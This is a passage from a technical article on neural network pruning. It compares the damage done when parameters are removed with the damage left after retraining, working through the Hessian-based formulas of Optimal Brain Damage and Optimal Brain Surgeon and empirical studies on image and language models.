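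Later work found more cases in which inheriting weights helped. In *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020), Ye, Gong and colleagues pruned compact networks designed for phones and found that fine-tuning beat training from scratch by 0.8 to 2.6 points. They suggest that small networks are harder to train from random values. Wang and colleagues attributed Liu and colleagues' result to the low learning rate used for fine-tuning. With a better rate, even a simple filter-pruning method outperformed training from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also reports tests that generally favour fine-tuning, and clearly do on ImageNet. The original finding therefore doesn't hold for pruning in general, but it does show that a good score after retraining is not enough to establish that the surviving weights were valuable.

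A reduced network trained from scratch can still depend on the original network, because the trained original may have determined its shape. Liu and colleagues compared shapes found by pruning a VGG network with evenly thinned ones, starting every network from random values. The pruned shapes needed a fifth as many parameters to reach the same accuracy. Theory also supports the value of selection. For two-layer networks, Ye and colleagues proved that the loss can fall in proportion to 1/n² when n units are picked one at a time from a sufficiently large network, while the known guarantee for training n units directly is roughly 1/n. The faster rate holds even if the large network's weights are random, so choosing which units to keep can itself be a form of learning.

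### Half a language model

The most thorough comparison for language models comes from Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They then used six methods to remove about half of its parameters and retrained each reduced model on 50 billion new tokens. For each reduced model, they also trained two versions from scratch, one on the same 50 billion tokens and the other on all 250 billion, the total from the original training and the retraining.

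Two of the methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, remove individual weights. Each has an unstructured version, which can remove weights anywhere in a layer, and a "2:4" version, which must keep two of every four neighbouring weights. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The intact model's perplexity was 9.0.

| Method | What it removes | Before retraining | After 50B tokens of retraining | From scratch, 50B tokens | From scratch, 250B tokens |
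|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Layers | 364.2 | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Minitron width | Channels | 36,761.5 | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| FLAP | Channels and heads | 57.0 | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Structures chosen by training a mask | 15.2 | 8.63 | 11.28 | 8.85 |
| Wanda 2:4 | Weights | 67.1 | 9.15 | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| Wanda unstructured | Weights | 15.0 | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |
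| SparseGPT 2:4 | Weights | 20.3 | 8.90 | 10.54 | 8.65 |
| SparseGPT unstructured | Weights | 11.9 | 8.44 | 10.47 | 8.59 |

The Minitron width model is the most striking case of severe immediate damage that retraining almost entirely repaired. After pruning, its perplexity was 36,761.5. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000, and the pruned model was not much better than that. After retraining, its perplexity was 9.01, almost exactly the same as the intact model's.

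Pruning raised the loss by 8.3, and retraining removed essentially all of that increase. But a model that inherited no weights came within 0.22 of the intact model's loss after training on the same 50 billion tokens. Fresh learning could therefore have supplied nearly all of the recovery, so the fall in perplexity from 36,761.5 to 9.01 is very weak evidence that the surviving weights had kept the model's abilities. The gap between the pruned model's final perplexity of 9.01 and the fresh model's 11.17, a difference of 0.21 in loss, is better evidence. It shows that the inherited weights gave the pruned model an advantage with this amount of training.

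That advantage was largest early on:

| Training tokens | Minitron width, retrained | Same architecture, from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 9.58 | 19.26 |
| 30 billion | 8.03 | 12.55 |
| 50 billion | 9.01 | 11.17 |
| 250 billion | 7.60 | 8.69 |
| 500 billion | 7.14 | 8.15 |

The pruned model did better after 10 billion tokens than the model trained from scratch did after 50 billion, so it was not relearning everything at the usual speed. Xu and colleagues attribute its very poor starting score to badly scaled internal signals. If so, repairing that scaling would account for a large part of the early recovery, which could be tested by retraining only the normalization parameters. By 500 billion tokens the gap in loss had shrunk from 0.70 to 0.13, as one would expect if the starting values matter less with larger training budgets.

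At 250 billion tokens the pruned model's perplexity was well below the intact model's 9.0, which makes D_B negative. The intact model had seen only 200 billion tokens, and the retraining text was new to it, so the negative value doesn't show that the removed channels were harmful. Separating the effect of the removal from the benefit of more training would require training the intact model on the same extra text and using that as the baseline.

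In the same table, perplexity rises from 8.03 to 9.01 between 30 and 50 billion tokens of retraining, although more training should have lowered it. Removing 62.5% of the parameters by the same method, rather than 50%, and retraining on 50 billion tokens gave a better result of about 8.6. The 9.01 may therefore come from an unusually poor run, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs. This affects their comparison with a model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, because that model's perplexity was between 8.03 and 9.01.

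With more severe pruning, retraining the remaining parameters can be no better than training from scratch. When Xu and colleagues kept only two of the 32 layers, the retrained model had a perplexity of 25.48, compared with 25.16 for a model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. When they pruned channels to reach the same size, the retrained model still had an advantage of about five points in average accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning tests.

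Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained pruning keeps more of its advantage over training from scratch when the model trained from scratch gets the full 250 billion tokens. Both unstructured methods stayed ahead, while layer removal fell behind. But both 2:4 versions had worse perplexity than training from scratch, and FLAP and Sheared LLaMA had better perplexity despite removing larger structures. The unstructured methods led by only about one point of average accuracy, and they did worse on some individual tests.

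One proposed explanation is that individual surviving weights hold information that a smaller dense model can't easily inherit. Another is that networks with weights missing in a fixed, scattered pattern are hard to train from random values, which would bias the comparison in favor of pruning. But when trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens, these networks reached lower perplexities (8.57 to 8.65) than networks with whole structures removed (8.69 to 9.01), so any extra difficulty in training them did not lead to worse results.

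## Both quantities in a quadratic model of the loss

Experimenters usually have to measure both kinds of damage, but both have exact formulas when the loss is a quadratic function of the parameters with a single lowest point. Smooth losses are roughly quadratic close to a minimum, so the formulas also approximate the damage in real networks. In the quadratic model, retraining can undo part of the damage from removing a parameter only if that parameter interacts with others.

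### The loss near a minimum

Let θ hold the trained values of the parameters, and let δ hold a change to each of them. After the change, the loss is approximately

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for parameter i and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to parameters i and j. The square table of all the Hᵢⱼ is the Hessian, H. A diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ measures how sharply the loss bends when parameter i moves alone. An off-diagonal entry Hᵢⱼ measures interaction, meaning how much a move in parameter i changes the slope for parameter j. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the rise in loss is just the last term, ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, which mathematicians abbreviate as ½ δᵀHδ. For now, assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction, so that H has an inverse, H⁻¹.

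### Removing a parameter while the others stay fixed

To remove parameter k, set δₖ = −θₖ and leave every other change at zero. Only one term of the double sum survives:

D₀(k) = ½ Hₖₖθₖ².

This is the curvature score from the first section. Le Cun, Denker and Solla call it the parameter's saliency in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). They make three approximating assumptions: that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is close to quadratic, and that the damage from removing several parameters is the sum of their separate damages. The third assumption amounts to ignoring the off-diagonal entries of H, which saves a lot of computation. Their network had about 2,600 parameters, so the full Hessian had about 6.5 million entries, while the diagonal alone takes about as much computation as the gradient. When only one parameter is removed, ignoring the off-diagonal entries introduces no error,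 because they don't appear in the formula.

The network recognized handwritten and printed digits. Removing parameters in order of saliency raised the training error considerably less than removing them in order of magnitude, and random removal raised it so much that the curve would not fit on the same plot. The summed saliencies predicted the damage well for about the first 800 parameters, or 30%, but after that the real damage exceeded the prediction. Le Cun and colleagues attribute this to the interactions between parameters they had ignored, which mattered more as removals accumulated, and to the quadratic approximation, which is worse for the larger parameters that were now being removed.

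All of this concerns immediate damage. When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the pruned networks, the error on both training and test data stayed almost level until they had removed 1,500 parameters, or 60%. The saliency formula does not predict this, because it treats the surviving parameters as fixed. They plotted the error after retraining only for pruning by their own score, so the plot doesn't show whether pruning by magnitude would have done as well.

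### Removing a parameter while the others readjust

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), let the other parameters move. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the change δ that does the least damage among all those that set parameter k to zero:

minimize ½ δᵀHδ subject to δₖ + θₖ = 0.

A Lagrange multiplier turns a problem with a condition attached into an ordinary one. It is an extra unknown, λ, that multiplies the condition:

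½ δᵀHδ + λ(δₖ + θₖ).

At the best δ, the derivative of this expression with respect to every entry of δ is zero. That gives

Hδ + λeₖ = 0, and therefore δ = −λH⁻¹eₖ,

where eₖ is a list with a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. The kth entry of this δ is −λ[H⁻¹]ₖₖ. It has to equal −θₖ, so λ = θₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ, and the best change is

δ = −(θₖ/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ.

To find the cost, use Hδ = −λeₖ again. Then ½ δᵀHδ = −½ λδₖ = ½ λθₖ, which is

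D_∞(k) = ½ θₖ²/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ.

*Early Brain Damage* (Tresp, Neuneier and Zimmermann) describes this as the increase in loss when the weight is set to zero and all the other weights are retrained. If the loss is quadratic, this is the damage that remains after unlimited retraining.

D_∞(k) can never exceed D₀(k), because leaving the other parameters unchanged is one of the options the minimization considers. Whether the two are equal depends on the slopes of the loss right after the removal. The slope for each surviving parameter i has changed from zero to −Hᵢₖθₖ. If any of these slopes is not zero, moving that parameter a little lowers the loss, so D_∞(k) is smaller than D₀(k). If they are all zero, the surviving parameters are already at their best values and retraining can't reduce the loss. So if θₖ ≠ 0, the two damages are equal exactly when Hᵢₖ = 0 for every other parameter i.

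Dividing one formula by the other gives the recoverability:

R_∞(k) = 1 − 1/(Hₖₖ[H⁻¹]ₖₖ).

The parameter's value cancels out, so in this model the size of a weight affects how much damage removing it causes, but not the share of that damage that retraining can undo.

Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian, which represent interactions between parameters, in every network they examined, though these networks were small. Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, worked with larger networks and describe Hessians as tending to be concentrated on the diagonal. Even so, their pruned networks were more accurate when the pruning method kept more of the off-diagonal entries.

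### An example with three parameters

Suppose that training ends with three parameters a, b and c all equal to 1, and that the Hessian has H_aa = H_bb = 1, H_ab = 0.95, H_cc = 0.3 and zeros everywhere else. Above its minimum, the loss is

½[(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² + 1.9(a − 1)(b − 1) + 0.3(c − 1)²].

The parameters a and b have nearly the same effect on the model. The loss rises steeply if their sum changes, but hardly at all if one increases and the other decreases by the same amount. The parameter c affects the loss independently of a and b.

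Setting a to zero raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5, and setting c to zero raises it by ½ × 0.3 × 1² = 0.15. Parameter a is therefore more than three times as important as c when measured by immediate damage.

Retraining the remaining parameters after ablation changes the ranking. With a fixed at zero, the part of the loss that depends on b is ½[1 + (b − 1)² − 1.9(b − 1)], which is lowest at b = 1.95. The damage there is ½(1 − 0.95²) = 0.04875. The general formula gives the same value, since [H⁻¹]_aa = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.26 and ½/10.26 ≈ 0.049. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes this kind of compensation as shifting the removed weight's drive onto remaining inputs that correlate with it. No other parameter can compensate for removing c, so its damage stays at 0.15, which makes c about three times as important as a after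 retraining.

| Removed | Immediate damage | Damage after readjustment | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (or b) | 0.5 | 0.049 | 90% |
| c | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% |
| a and c | 0.65 | 0.199 | 69% |
| a and b | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0% |

Removing a and b together raises the loss by ½(1 + 1 + 1.9) = 1.95, and retraining does not reduce this increase, because c does not interact with either of them. When a set S of parameters is removed, the immediate damage in this model is ½ θ_SᵀH_SSθ_S, where the subscript S keeps only the entries for the removed parameters. *S³* (2026), a paper on pruning weights in blocks, gives the corresponding formula for the damage after the remaining parameters are readjusted, ½ θ_Sᵀ([H⁻¹]_SS)⁻¹θ_S.

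So a score that works well for single parameters can pick a bad set. If an experimenter removes two of the three parameters based on a single ranking by damage after readjustment, the lowest two are a and b, at 0.049 each, and removing both raises the loss by 1.95. A single ranking by immediate damage picks c and either a or b, which raises the loss by 0.199 after retraining. Duplicate units cause the same problem, except that here the overlap between a and b shows up only after retraining.

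Hassibi and Stork avoid it by removing one weight at a time and updating the others before choosing again. After a is removed, b moves to 1.95. Removing b would now add ½ × 1.95² ≈ 1.90 to the loss, so the method removes c next. The immediate damage from removing b was 0.5 in the original network and rises to 1.90 in the readjusted one because b now compensates for the missing a.

Singh and Alistarh explain why nobody solves the problem exactly for large sets. Removing two parameters requires two multipliers, which depend on each other unless the matching off-diagonal entry of H⁻¹ is zero, and each further removal enlarges the system of equations. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) split the task in two. They first look for a set with low immediate damage, including the effects of interactions between weights, by repeatedly swapping weights in and out. They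 then compute the best update for the remaining weights. This is tractable, but they note that even perfect solutions to both halves would not guarantee the best set overall.

Yu and colleagues are looking for weights whose removals cancel out. If the interaction in the example has the opposite sign, so that H_ab = −0.95, removing a alone still raises the loss by 0.5 at once and by 0.049 after readjustment. In the original example, b grew to 1.95 to replace a. Here b mostly served to offset a, so training shrinks it to 0.05 once a is gone. Removing both parameters raises the loss by only 0.05. The immediate damage from removing a and the recovery afterwards are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what happened to b or removing both parameters.

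### Mistakes that retraining can't undo

In the original example, Optimal Brain Damage would remove c first, because its immediate damage is lowest. The loss would then stay 0.15 above its minimum however long the experimenter retrained. Optimal Brain Surgeon would remove a or b, and the loss would end up 0.049 above its minimum.

Hassibi and Stork found something similar in a real network with only nine weights. It computed XOR, so its output should be on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to remove. When they removed Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice and applied that method's update, the network still made no errors, without further training. After either of the other removals, the error stayed above zero even with retraining. When they trained the network again from other starting values, the other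 two methods sometimes picked a suitable weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

They concluded that it is "wishful thinking" to expect retraining to fix everything after many weights are wrongly removed. But the XOR network had hardly any spare weights, so retraining had few ways to compensate. A large network may offer many more.

### The ranking depends on when retraining stops

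Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, describes the curve from D₀ to D_∞. Its time t corresponds to the number of steps times the learning rate.

With a removed, the slope of the loss for b is b − 1.95, so b moves according to

db/dt = 1.95 − b, which gives b(t) = 1.95 − 0.95e^(−t).

The damage above its final level is half the squared distance from b to 1.95, so

D_t(a) = 0.04875 + 0.45125e^(−2t).

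| t | Value of b | Damage from removing a | Damage from removing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.215 | 0.150 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.149 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.110 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.057 | 0.150 |
| no limit | 1.95 | 0.049 | 0.150 |

Removing a causes more damage than removing c until t ≈ 0.75, and less after that. Which of the two an experimenter reports as more important therefore depends on whether they stop fine-tuning before or after that point.

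The learning rate also changes which parameter ranks first. After 100 ordinary steps at a rate of 0.01, the damage from removing a is 0.109, so c ranks first. After 100 steps at 0.001, the damage is still 0.418, so a ranks first. If the experimenter allows only c to change, the damage from removing a stays at 0.5 however long training continues, because b can't compensate.

With more surviving parameters, the recoverable damage is a sum of terms like 0.45125e^(−2t), each shrinking at its own rate. Damage shrinks quickly in directions where the loss is steep but can persist for a long time in flat directions. The order of two parameters by remaining damage may therefore switch more than once during retraining, so a ranking by damage after retraining means little without the amount of retraining used.

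### The same distinction in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. Its usual loss, the average squared error, is quadratic in the coefficients, so both formulas hold exactly. Immediate damage is how much the loss rises when someone sets a coefficient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Damage after unlimited retraining is how much it rises when someone drops the variable and refits the equation.

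Suppose an equation predicts people's height in shoes from the lengths of their left and right legs and the thickness of their soles. In suitable units, all three coefficients are 1. Each input is measured from its average. The two leg lengths each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Sole thickness has a variance of 0.3 and is uncorrelated with either leg length. If the loss is half the average squared error, this is the earlier example with a, b and c. Setting the left-leg coefficient to zero makes the predictions much worse, because the equation then counts only one leg. If the other coefficients are then refitted, the predictions are almost as good as before, because the right-leg coefficient rises to 1.95.

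In this comparison, recoverability is the share of an input's variance that the other inputs can predict. For the left leg, this is 0.95², or about 90%. Statisticians call the ratio D₀/D_∞, here 10.3, the variance inflation factor and use it to spot inputs that largely repeat one another.

A standard test for whether to drop a variable from a regression divides its coefficient by its standard error. In ordinary regression, the square of this ratio is proportional to the rise in squared error after dropping the variable and refitting, so it ranks variables exactly as Optimal Brain Surgeon would. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (Ko, Oehmcke and Gieseke, 2019) bases a pruning score on this idea. The score divides the size of each weight by the sum of a constant and an estimate of the weight's uncertainty, which is based on how much the weight fluctuates late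 in training.

A low value on this test isn't proof that the fitted equation doesn't use the variable. The equation uses the left leg's length in every prediction, even though the test may make that variable look dispensable.

Researchers now also use regression to apply Optimal Brain Surgeon to large models. They take one layer at a time, rather than expanding the loss of the whole network, and choose which weights to remove and how to change the others so that the layer's outputs on sample data stay close to the originals. This splits into a separate least-squares problem for each row of the layer's weights, with H = 2XXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs (*OBS-Diff*, 2025). *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) uses the same approach for language models.

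SparseGPT, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues compared, works this way, adjusting the surviving weights as it prunes. Its perplexity "before retraining" therefore already includes some recovery, whereas Wanda's reflects only immediate ablation damage because Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged.

### Where the quadratic model fails

The quadratic model is reliable only for small changes. Laurent and colleagues note that its error grows with the cube of the distance the parameters move, so doubling the distance makes the error about eight times as large. When they pruned by Optimal Brain Damage in a single step of unrestricted size, the loss diverged on all five random seeds.

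Letting the remaining weights readjust doesn't solve this problem. Hassibi, Stork and colleagues pruned a classifier with 64 weights in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a follow-up to the original paper. For most of the first 24 removals, Optimal Brain Surgeon kept the training error lower than Optimal Brain Damage with retraining did. After that it did badly, and they suggest that the second-order approximation may have broken down. The formula for damage after readjustment is also more prone to this problem than the formula for immediate damage, because it relies on changing the remaining weights as well as removing one. In the three-parameter example, readjustment nearly doubles b.

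These moves can be very large when the loss is almost flat in some direction. Hassibi and Stork point out that the Hessian of a trained network normally has completely flat directions, in which case H⁻¹ does not exist. They add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which makes the inverse computable and penalizes large changes to the weights. With a larger constant, the surviving weights stay closer to their old values, much as they would after only a little retraining. The score then includes that penalty as well as the damage, so it can exceed both D₀ and D_∞.

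A different problem arises when training stops before reaching a minimum, often on purpose to keep the network from fitting noise in its training data, because the slopes of the loss then aren't zero. For example, a single weight might have loss ½(w − 1)² and stop training at w = 0.8. The Optimal Brain Damage formula estimates the immediate damage from removing it as ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The actual damage is 0.48, because the loss rises from 0.02 at w = 0.8 to 0.5 at w = 0. Tresp and colleagues correct the estimate by adding −gw, the slope term from the expansion. The slope g is −0.2, so this adds 0.16 and gives the correct 0.48. Adding a further g²/2H, here 0.02, gives 0.5, which is how much removing the weight would have raised the loss if training had finished first.

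Stopping training early also makes recovery harder to measure, because some of the improvement during retraining just continues the original training. Hassibi and colleagues saw this in their 64-weight network, which was not quite at a minimum. Over the first few removals, Optimal Brain Damage with retraining brought the training error below its starting value. As with the language models of Xu and colleagues, a fair baseline is the intact network after the same extra training.

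Finally, the loss of a real network has many minima, and a quadratic model can represent only one of them. The formula for D_∞ describes the best readjustment near the trained values. It accounts for small changes that repair offsets or re-use information other units already carry, but not for distant solutions, such as one in which a unit with no response to closed loops has become a loop detector. Even where the quadratic model is accurate nearby, the true damage after unlimited retraining can be lower than the formula gives, because there may be a better solution farther away.

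In the digit network, for example, the true damage after unlimited retraining is the same for all 20 units in the first hidden layer. The Optimal Brain Surgeon formula for sets would still generally give 20 different values, because it depends on what each unit computes in this particular trained network.

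## How well immediate damage predicts performance after retraining

In the three-parameter example, removing a does more damage than removing c at first, but less after some retraining. To test how often such reversals happen in real networks, an experimenter makes many pruned versions of one network, measures the immediate damage to each, retrains them all on the same budget, and calculates the rank correlation between the damage and the final performance. The correlation is strong in tiny networks that lose only a few units. In larger networks it is usually weak and often close to zero, although the choice of which versions to compare explains part of the weakness.

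### Four criteria and three networks

Laurent and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2020. They used four criteria to choose which weights to remove: magnitude, the curvature score of Optimal Brain Damage, gradient times value, and a score that adds the gradient and curvature terms. For every criterion except magnitude, they also varied the number of pruning steps, up to 140, and the size of a penalty on removing large weights. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

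They pruned three networks. They removed 98.85% of the weights from a small classifier of handwritten digits, and 95.6% from VGG11 and PreActResNet18, which sort the small photos of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. They then retrained each pruned network for as long as they had trained the original, between 200 and 400 epochs.

The table shows how many percentage points pruning added to the error, with each criterion at its best setting. The last column gives Spearman's ρ across all runs between the immediate rise in training loss and the added error after retraining.

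| Network | Magnitude, before retraining | Combined score, before | Magnitude, after | Combined score, after | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 72.1 | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| VGG11 | 56.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.27 |
| PreActResNet18 | 74.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

On VGG11, the combined score avoided about 50 points of immediate error, but after retraining it was only 0.3 points ahead. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the difference in loss between the two criteria disappeared within one epoch. The settings that did the least immediate damage did not produce the best retrained networks.

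Poor retraining could have caused the weak correlations, so Laurent and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. Better combinations made the final networks more accurate but did not strengthen the correlations.

The choice of which weights to remove still matters. When Laurent and colleagues removed the same share of weights at random, the digit classifier still had 47% error after retraining, compared with 3 to 4% for the other criteria. The CIFAR-10 networks pruned this way did not recover with retraining and stayed at 90% error, the same as guessing among ten categories. Accuracy right after pruning would have been a poor predictor of this difference. Magnitude pruning had left PreActResNet18 with 79% error, not far from guessing, but retraining brought it back to within 0.2 points of the original.

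This random baseline removes about the same share of weights from every layer, while a criterion that ranks all the weights together can remove a larger share from some layers than from others. The failure could therefore come from how much was removed from each layer, not from which weights were removed.

When Laurent and colleagues removed 89.3% of VGG11's weights, the network returned to its original performance after retraining. When they removed 98.6%, it performed no better than random guessing, whichever pruning criterion they used. At both levels, there were no differences in final performance for immediate damage to predict. The researchers suspected that the relation between immediate damage and final performance might be clearer at intermediate sparsities, but thought that testing this would take a more powerful model.

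### Every possible removal from a tiny network

Feng and colleagues posted a much larger study in December 2024 and revised it in 2026. They trained 37,000 models, many of them versions of LeNet5-Mini, a digit classifier with three convolutional layers of ten filters each. There are only 45 ways to remove two filters out of ten, and 252 ways to remove five, so they could do oracle pruning within one layer without approximation. They removed every possible set, measured the loss on the training data, and retrained each pruned model for 30 epochs. They did this three times per set.

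The table gives Kendall's τ between the loss right after pruning and the accuracy after retraining. Low loss should go with high accuracy, so −1 would be perfect agreement.

| Filters removed from one layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

With two filters gone, the less damaged version ended up more accurate in 80 to 88% of pairs. With eight gone, the relation had vanished in the third layer and reversed in the first. Pruning several layers at once weakened it too. Removing half the filters from two layers gave values between −0.01 and −0.26, and removing half from all three gave −0.14. (These figures must come from samples, since two layers alone allow 252 × 252 = 63,504 combinations, more than all the models in the study.)

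Feng and colleagues call oracle pruning valid when τ is stronger than 0.2 in the right direction and its p-value is below 5%. This is a low bar, because at 0.2 the immediate measurement orders only 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

They also report an anomaly ratio, which is the share of all the versions that did better after retraining than the one with the least immediate damage, the version oracle pruning would choose. For a useful criterion, the ratio should be well below 50%. When they removed half the filters from the first and third layers of LeNet5-Mini, it was 68%.

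### Larger image networks

Trying every set of filters is impossible in networks of ordinary size, so Feng and colleagues removed random halves of the filters in most layers. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Network | Dataset | τ between immediate loss and final accuracy | Anomaly ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
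| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

If greater immediate damage predicted lower accuracy after retraining, all three values of τ would have been negative. For ResNet56 and VGG19, immediate loss was almost unrelated to the final order. For ResNet18, the relation was weakly positive, and the more damaged network ended up more accurate in about 60% of pairs.

Each anomaly ratio depends only on where the network with the lowest immediate loss in the sample finished. If immediate loss were irrelevant, that network would be equally likely to finish anywhere, and the ratio could take any value from 0 to 100%. A single result of 25% is therefore hardly evidence that low damage helped, nor is 71% much evidence that it hurt. Feng and colleagues take the two lower ratios as a sign that oracle pruning did better than random pruning on the ResNets, but the correlations are much more informative because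 they use every network in the sample.

Pruning gradually did not make immediate damage a better predictor of final accuracy. Feng and colleagues pruned ResNet50 in five rounds, removing 10% of the parameters each time and retraining after each round. Under two learning-rate schedules, the τ between the damage measured at any round and the final accuracy was between −0.08 and 0.08.

Feng and colleagues attribute the breakdown of this relation to the growing complexity of the task. The correlation weakened when they trained the same LeNet5-Mini network on two harder sets of images, one of clothing and one of Japanese characters, and also when they made the network wider or deeper. The experiments with harder images are good evidence for their explanation because the number of filters did not change. The experiments with wider networks are more ambiguous, for a reason explained below.

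### Ten vision transformers and four language models

The two largest networks in the study needed too much computation to retrain many times. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention heads, as language models do. Feng and colleagues pruned half of it in ten random ways and retrained each version for up to 300 epochs on ImageNet.

Because there are so few networks, the paper counts counterexamples, which are pairs in which the version with the lower immediate loss ended up less accurate. The counterexample ratio is their share of all pairs. Without ties, it equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is calculated between immediate loss and final accuracy, so it gives the same information as τ. For ViT-B/16, 26 of the 45 pairs (58%) were counterexamples, which corresponds to a τ of 0.16. The p-value was 60%.

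The ten pruned networks had immediate losses between 6.98 and 7.07. A classifier that gave each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories the same probability would have a loss of ln 1000 ≈ 6.91, so all ten were slightly worse than a classifier that ignored the picture. With every network broken and the losses so close together, it would be surprising if ranking the networks by immediate loss predicted their accuracy after retraining, which ranged from 74.1% to 76.3%. We can't tell from this result whether damage predicts recovery in vision transformers that still work after pruning.

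Feng and colleagues removed about 44% of the weights in the language component of TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a language model that also takes images as input. They chose which weights to remove by magnitude and tried four ways of dividing the removals among the layers.

| How they divided the removals | Immediate loss | Average score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| By each layer's share of unusually large weights | 1.35 | 61.4 |
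| Equally across layers | 1.24 | 61.4 |
| By one ranking of all the weights | 1.17 | 61.0 |
| By an analysis of each layer's main components | 1.16 | 61.0 |

The two versions with the most immediate damage had the best scores after retraining. In five of the six pairs, the version with more immediate damage has the higher average as printed by Feng and colleagues. Those averages divide the sum of five test scores by four. The table above divides by five, which turns one of these pairs into a tie and leaves four. The best and worst versions are less than 0.4 points apart, after one retraining run each. Five or more reversed pairs out of six would occur by chance about 17% of the time. TinyLLaVA shows that lower immediate loss does not guarantee a better retrained model, but four models are too few to show that the two are generally unrelated.

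### Why a short retraining works better

Feng and colleagues also retrained each pruned network for only 10% of the full run, with the learning-rate schedule shortened to fit. The resulting accuracies were highly correlated with those after full retraining. A short run can predict which pruned network will end up best far better than the damage measured before any retraining.

The quadratic model suggests why, since some of the damage in it shrinks quickly and some slowly or not at all. Suppose that networks P and Q have these losses above the original, where t = 1 is the end of the full retraining:

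P: 2e^(−50t) + 0.05

Q: 1e^(−50t) + 0.10

At the start (t = 0), P has a damage of 2.05 and Q has 1.10, so P looks much worse. After a tenth of the retraining (t = 0.1), the large terms are almost gone, and P is at 0.063 and Q at 0.107. P ends at 0.05 and Q at 0.10. The order at t = 0.1 matches the final order because both reflect the damage that retraining repairs slowly or not at all, while the order at t = 0 mostly reflects damage that soon disappears.

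Damage from outdated normalization statistics, for example, disappears quickly. In *EagleEye*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) made 50 pruned versions of MobileNet V1, a compact image network, by removing a different random share of the filters from each layer. They measured each version's accuracy twice before fine-tuning, first with the means and variances stored in the original network and then, without changing any weights, with values recomputed from a small part of the training images. The τ between accuracy before and after fine-tuning was 0.06 with the stored statistics and 0.68 with the recomputed ones.

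Part of that second figure could simply reflect size, since a version that kept more filters should do better both before and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test on versions that needed the same amount of computation:

| Computation kept | τ with old statistics | τ with new statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −0.003 | 0.66 |
| 62.5% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.64 |

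In this network, much of the error in predicting performance from immediate damage came from the normalization layers, not from the lost filters. Any retraining updates the normalization statistics, which would help a short run predict the result of a long one. Two things limit how far this explains the other results. First, the MobileNet versions still differed in how many filters each layer kept, whereas the versions of each image network in Feng and colleagues' study all had the same shape, and nobody has shown that updating the statistics would help as much there. Second, the VGG11 that Laurent and colleagues pruned had no batch normalization, so its weak correlation must have another cause.

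The ranking of pruned language models also changes early in retraining. In the original Minitron experiments, described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to about half its size and retrained it to match the original's predictions. The table shows how far the predictions of four pruned versions were from the original's before retraining, and the versions' ordinary loss on new text after 1.8 billion tokens of retraining.

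| What they removed | Distance before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and attention heads | 5.07 | 2.101 |
| Layers, neurons, heads and embedding channels | 5.35 | 2.062 |
| Neurons, heads and embedding channels | 6.33 | 2.049 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 2.155 |

Embedding channels are the entries of the running total that passes from layer to layer. Three of the six pairs kept their order and three reversed, so τ is 0. The reversals were all among the three versions that started fairly close together. The version with only layers removed started far behind and stayed last, even though it kept the most parameters of the three versions whose sizes the paper compares.

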